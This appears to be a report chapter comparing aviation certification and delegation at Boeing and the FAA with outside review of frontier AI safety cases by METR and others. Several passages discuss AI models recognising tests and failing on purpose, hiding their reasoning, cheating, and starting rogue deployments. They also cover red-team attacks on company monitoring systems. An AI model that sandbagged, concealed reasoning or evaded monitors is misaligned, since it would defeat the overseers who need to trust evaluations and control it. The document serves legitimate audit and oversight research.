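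Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questions whether developers should write safety cases at all. Feakins and colleagues report his view that the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod's safety case shows that Greenblatt's worry is realistic, but the DeepMind review shows a benefit of the format. DeepMind had stated its premises separately, so reviewers could challenge the one about human oversight without disputing any test result.

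More evidence about development would not remove the need for good tests. Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case, based partly on published AI research. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those percentages come from tests, so the sketch depends partly on the kind of evidence they consider insufficient by itself.

Anthropic's answer about training pressure was more useful than a record of completed steps because it affected how much anyone could trust the model's written reasoning. Reviewers should probably look first for development records that could change how a test result is interpreted.

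### Where engineering tests and AI tests differ

Much of the engineers' method carries over easily to frontier AI, although the tests are harder to compare. A reviewer can ask any developer to define the system and its setting, state the assumptions, search for hazards independently and say what would invalidate the case.

| Question | Battery, valve or engine | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Could it behave differently because it is in a test? | Only if someone designed it to | Possibly, without anyone intending it |
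| What does poor performance show? | Usually a real limit | Perhaps only that the testers failed to draw out an ability |
| Why should the result hold in use? | Known physics, if the conditions match | Mainly because the test resembles the real task |
| What happens after a change? | Engineers can often trace which parts it affects | Further training can change unrelated behaviour |

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. People had written that software to cheat, and investigators could find it in the code. An AI model might instead learn during training to recognise tests, leaving no separate piece of code to find.

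The possibility that a model fails tests on purpose limits what more testing can prove. As a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers are 90% confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test, and one with it fails 5% of the time when it tries. A single failure would raise the reviewers' confidence to 99.4%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a capable model would recognise every such test and fail on purpose. One failure then raises confidence to only 96.4%, and a thousand failures raise it to 96.8%. The remaining doubt is almost entirely about deliberate failure, and more tests of the same kind can't reduce it.

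METR recommended that Anthropic measure how often its models recognise tests and whether they behave differently when they do. It also suggested giving models extra training in hiding their reasoning, to find out how well they could do it. Failure after such training would be better evidence that a model cannot hide its reasoning than failure when testers had simply asked it to try.

Even an honest model may perform below its potential. METR thought Opus 4 might have completed hour-long software tasks reliably with a very expensive setup, such as one that chose the most common answer from 1,000 attempts, although it didn't think this would make sabotage likely. The Mythos 5.1 review estimated that people taking one biology test had received two to ten times the resources given to the model. A model's score can depend heavily on the testers' skill and budget, whereas the amount of gas a relief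 valve releases barely does.

Many tests also measure something simpler than the dangerous activity. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of DeepMind's were automatically graded questions with fixed answers. Results on these are easy to compare between models and companies. Answering questions about viruses is easier than growing one, so a very low score is reassuring. A high score is much less informative, since a model that answers well might still be unable to guide someone through laboratory work.

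Investigators could explain why the original test had misled the makers of the 787's battery, but reviewers of an AI model seldom have such an explanation. Anthropic tried to examine Opus 4.6's internal workings as part of its assessment, but METR still considered it a major weakness that the model might have recognised the tests.

Evidence also becomes outdated when a company trains a new model. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be evidence of the newer model's safety. After seeing confidential details of the changes in scale and training, METR thought the changes might be too large for evidence from Opus 4.5 to provide strong assurance. METR also found that Opus 4.6 seemed to cheat more often, though the comparison was not rigorous. Waymo could trace its school-bus fault to one software update, but frontier AI developers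 usually can't trace a change in a model's behaviour so precisely.

DeepMind makes a similar assumption. According to Barrett and colleagues, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next scheduled test will stay below the corresponding danger level. The safety of this assumption depends on how far abilities can rise between tests, and developers are trying to raise them. Situational awareness, for example, makes a model more useful, so ordinary commercial progress could invalidate DeepMind's safety case.

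Anthropic handles this better in one respect, because its sabotage reports list the conditions under which their conclusions would also apply to later models. METR found that the Opus 4.6 report left out one condition its argument relied on, that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. METR wanted Anthropic to state this assumption so that people would know to reconsider the conclusion if it stopped being true.

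## How access and independence affect what reviewers find

METR could ask Anthropic follow-up questions and get confidential answers, which is how it learned that Anthropic had misdescribed its training. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked mainly from published text and could not establish where the model would run. Five terms of a review explain much of this difference: who pays the reviewers, what they may see, whether they can run their own tests, who controls publication, and whether anyone can refuse approval because of the findings.

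Good terms don't guarantee a good review, since the Nimrod's independent adviser could have read every report and read none.

### Company staff who act for the FAA

The US government has delegated official aviation duties to private individuals since 1927, when the first "designees" were doctors who examined pilots. The Special Committee (2020), a panel that the US transportation secretary appointed after the 737 MAX crashes, counted about 7,500 designees, compared with about 1,340 staff in the part of the FAA that certifies aircraft. Some designees work alone, and others belong to a unit inside a manufacturer. Boeing pays the members of its unit, but they represent the FAA when they inspect a part or witness a test.

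Designees are not allowed to grant exemptions, approve unproven technology or write special conditions like those for the 787's battery. An FAA team supervises each company unit and audits it in detail every two years.

The FAA decides which tasks to keep according to risk, but when it decides, much of its information about the risk comes from the manufacturer. For the 737 MAX 8, it initially kept 58 of the 93 certification plans and made the other 35 eligible for delegation. A company can steer the regulator away from a new function by describing it as minor, and the FAA received its information about MCAS in fragments.

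The case for delegation is that engineers who work on a product every day know it better than officials who left industry years ago, and that the FAA's workload is heavy. From 2013 to 2017 the FAA issued 10,340 new approvals for parts manufacturing, in addition to its work on whole aircraft. The Special Committee thought that without designees the agency would face a backlog and fall behind new technology, and it called delegation "appropriate and effective".

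The committee also pointed to the fall in the US airline fatality rate, from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. This is weak evidence about delegation, because training, air traffic control and aircraft all improved over those years. The starting year was also unusually bad, with the loss of TWA Flight 800 and ValuJet Flight 592.

One argument against delegation is that designees depend on the company they are checking. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the designees who responded had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

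Delegation can also erode the regulator's expertise. The Special Committee noted that delegation had turned some FAA engineers and inspectors into "system managers". If the FAA delegates work because it lacks the expertise to do it, its staff get fewer chances to acquire that expertise and become less able to tell when a designee is wrong.

### The 2020 certification law

Congress tightened the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit, and a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a member's work breaks the law. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots, and how that system can fail.

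The FAA must now check the assumptions about human behaviour itself before it may delegate its review of the safety assessment for critical design features. Eleven months before this rule, the Special Committee had reported that no regulation required manufacturers to disclose their design assumptions. The rule should at least ensure that an FAA reviewer sees an assumption like Boeing's four-second pilot response, though the reviewer would still have to recognise that it was wrong.

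The law reduced the pressure on designees but did not remove it. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still affect a member's pay and layoff ranking.

### Alternate weeks at Boeing

The FAA approves an aircraft design separately from each aircraft built to it. It issues a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the manufacturing system. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. That certificate is mainly evidence on the third of the four questions about a control, whether the manufacturer built it as specified.

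The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. The FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing them for some aircraft from 29 September 2025, alternating weeks with the agency. On 20 July 2026, the agency returned the task to Boeing for all new aircraft of both types. The FAA (2026) explained that production quality findings over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

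This is a rare direct comparison between a company's reviewers and independent ones. The designs and factories were the same for both, and alternating by week should have split good and bad aircraft fairly evenly between them.

But the announcement gives no counts, and even a large difference might not show if serious faults are rare. Suppose each side certified 200 aircraft, an average of four in every 200 had a serious fault, and the FAA found all of them while Boeing's staff missed half. Boeing's staff would report at least as many faults as the FAA about 27% of the time by chance. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was watching the results.

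Comparing what two sides find can't reveal faults that both miss. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The NTSB found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place, and that Boeing had no record of the work in which someone had removed them. The FAA was issuing all MAX airworthiness certificates at the time, but its independence from Boeing was not enough for it to catch the fault. The cabin lining hid the missing bolts, and without a record of the work, nobody had a reason to look behind it.

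The FAA still approves new designs after the July decision. Airways Magazine's *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification* reports that on 28 September 2026 the FAA's administrator said the agency would withhold certification of the 737-10, the longest MAX, until Boeing resolved a software issue. Boeing had already completed 976 test flights. No outside evaluator of frontier AI can stop a release in this way.

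### Four levels of AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits of AI companies by how much confidence they justify. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much access and time auditors have.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, company statements, a few interviews | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
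| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Safety cases, incident records, samples of logs and training data, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

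At AAL-1, an auditor largely accepts the company's account of its own practices. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model being tested is the one the public uses. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had achieved. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

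The higher levels are meant to prevent abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. For example, an auditor who tested only Anthropic's public chatbot could have found its bioweapon filters working and missed that they were off for contractor chats.

The rules on independence become stricter too. AAL-2 auditors should have several sources of income and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and the companies they audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

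The levels are a reasoned proposal, but no one has yet tested how many more faults an AAL-2 audit would find than an AAL-1 audit. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing.

### METR's assessment of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was broader than its earlier reviews, which each covered a single Anthropic report. For the new report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI internally.

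METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to veto the report, but they could redact private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left, so the report may be subject to survivorship bias.

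METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected its judgement about which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Money does not explain this caution, because METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although it uses significant free access to their models. METR's *Updates* page lists about $71 million in new funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. If a company stopped cooperating, METR would lose evidence rather than income, so rules about who pays an evaluator can't make it fully independent.

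### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding and the company's, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up any right to block their reports, but it can still require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

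Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The blogger SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), and points out that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Some METR staff also have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of them.

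Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of bank examiners, whom a bank can't send home. The social ties are also a weakness, though METR disclosed them itself and has still published serious criticism of Anthropic. But METR has so far agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, so nobody knows how the arrangement would hold up if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

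Greater access can also leave the public with less of the evidence. Anthropic made five redactions in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had seen the redacted passages and, in its March review of the report, thought that publishing them would not have significantly improved public understanding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, drew on far more private data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

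Access is also of little use to evaluators who don't know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would help most with redacted evidence, because a second team could check the first team's result without the data being public.

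OpenAI followed with embedded assessments in mid-November 2026. It had let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they examined abilities such as deception and offensive hacking. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes new agreements under which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work inside OpenAI within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

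Delaying a reviewer's findings briefly so that a security hole can be repaired protects the public, but holding them until after a model's release would make them useless for deciding whether to release it. The agreed scope of the review also matters, because the company may not know where its worst problem is when it sets that scope.

### The White House accord and the EU code

Governments have also begun to ask for outside review. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The commitments are voluntary, and the hiring deadline falls a month before minimum standards for the companies'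 internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires developers who sign to have these models tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as by their own staff.

The code allows two main exceptions. A developer may skip the external tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe. It may also skip them if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is realistic given the shortage of evaluators, though a developer that sets demanding terms could make the shortage worse.

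The code requires developers, after a model's release, to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Testing this last version shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. The code gives evaluators no veto, but under the AI Act the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

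| Reviewers | Who pays | What they may see | Own tests? | Who controls publication | Can they refuse approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Boeing | Company records and the aircraft | Yes | Boeing and the FAA | Yes, for delegated tasks |
| FAA staff | US government | What Boeing submits or the FAA requests | Yes | The FAA | Yes |
| METR, across four developers | Mainly donors | Best internal models, private information | Yes | METR, subject to redactions | No |
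| METR inside Anthropic | Mainly donors | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Yes | METR, subject to narrow redactions | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Mainly donors, in METR's case | What each agreement covers | Within the agreed scope | The assessors, subject to redactions and requests for delay | No |
| Evaluators under the EU code | Normally the developer | Model versions, including one with few safeguards | Yes | Largely the developer | No, but the Commission can act |

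### Auditing a procedure and testing a control

An auditor can confirm that a company has software to monitor its AI agents, that staff receive the alerts and that a manager signs a monthly review, even if an agent could easily evade the monitoring. To find out whether the monitoring works, someone has to try to get bad behaviour past it.

In an exercise METR reported in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar result after one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring.

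These exercises tested whether controls worked. METR's assessment of the four developers had the same aim but relied partly on the companies' descriptions of their safeguards. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor tests the model but learns about the company mostly by reading. AAL-2 adds checks on whether staff follow the procedures, but these checks don't show that the procedures are good enough. The embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI could do either kind of work, depending on how they spend their time and, at OpenAI, on the agreed scope.

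The EU code's external evaluations test the model itself, mainly for what it can do. For now, the accord is closest to an audit of procedures, since an auditor can easily confirm that a company has formed a safety team and written down its internal controls. Whether it becomes more than that depends on the standards due in January.

To issue an airworthiness certificate, an inspector must check the aircraft itself against its design, but assumes that the design is adequate. During design approval, the FAA is supposed to assess whether the design is safe enough, but even then it accepts records of a disciplined process as evidence for complex software.

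### How much difference access makes

Very little research links the access reviewers have to the faults they find. The clearest example comes from one Anthropic report. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version that METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

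The two versions don't quite contradict each other, but the public one sounds much more certain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public version would have had less reason to question Anthropic on that point.

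The monitoring exercises are also encouraging, because each took only three weeks and revealed weaknesses that METR described as new. But they don't show how much access contributed to these findings, because the testers were also skilled and independent and had time to concentrate on one system, and no second team attempted the same task with less access.

Comparing fault counts across companies would not show how access affects what reviewers find. Companies with little to hide may offer more access, so the most closely examined companies could have the fewest faults. Companies might instead invite reviewers after an incident, in which case deep access would be associated with many faults.

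A fair test would give several teams the same model, safety case and number of hours, but different kinds of access. The developer could plant known weaknesses in a copy of its monitoring system, and the organisers could count how many each team found. This test would cost far less than a year of embedded review, and would help companies and regulators decide which kinds of access are worth the security risk.
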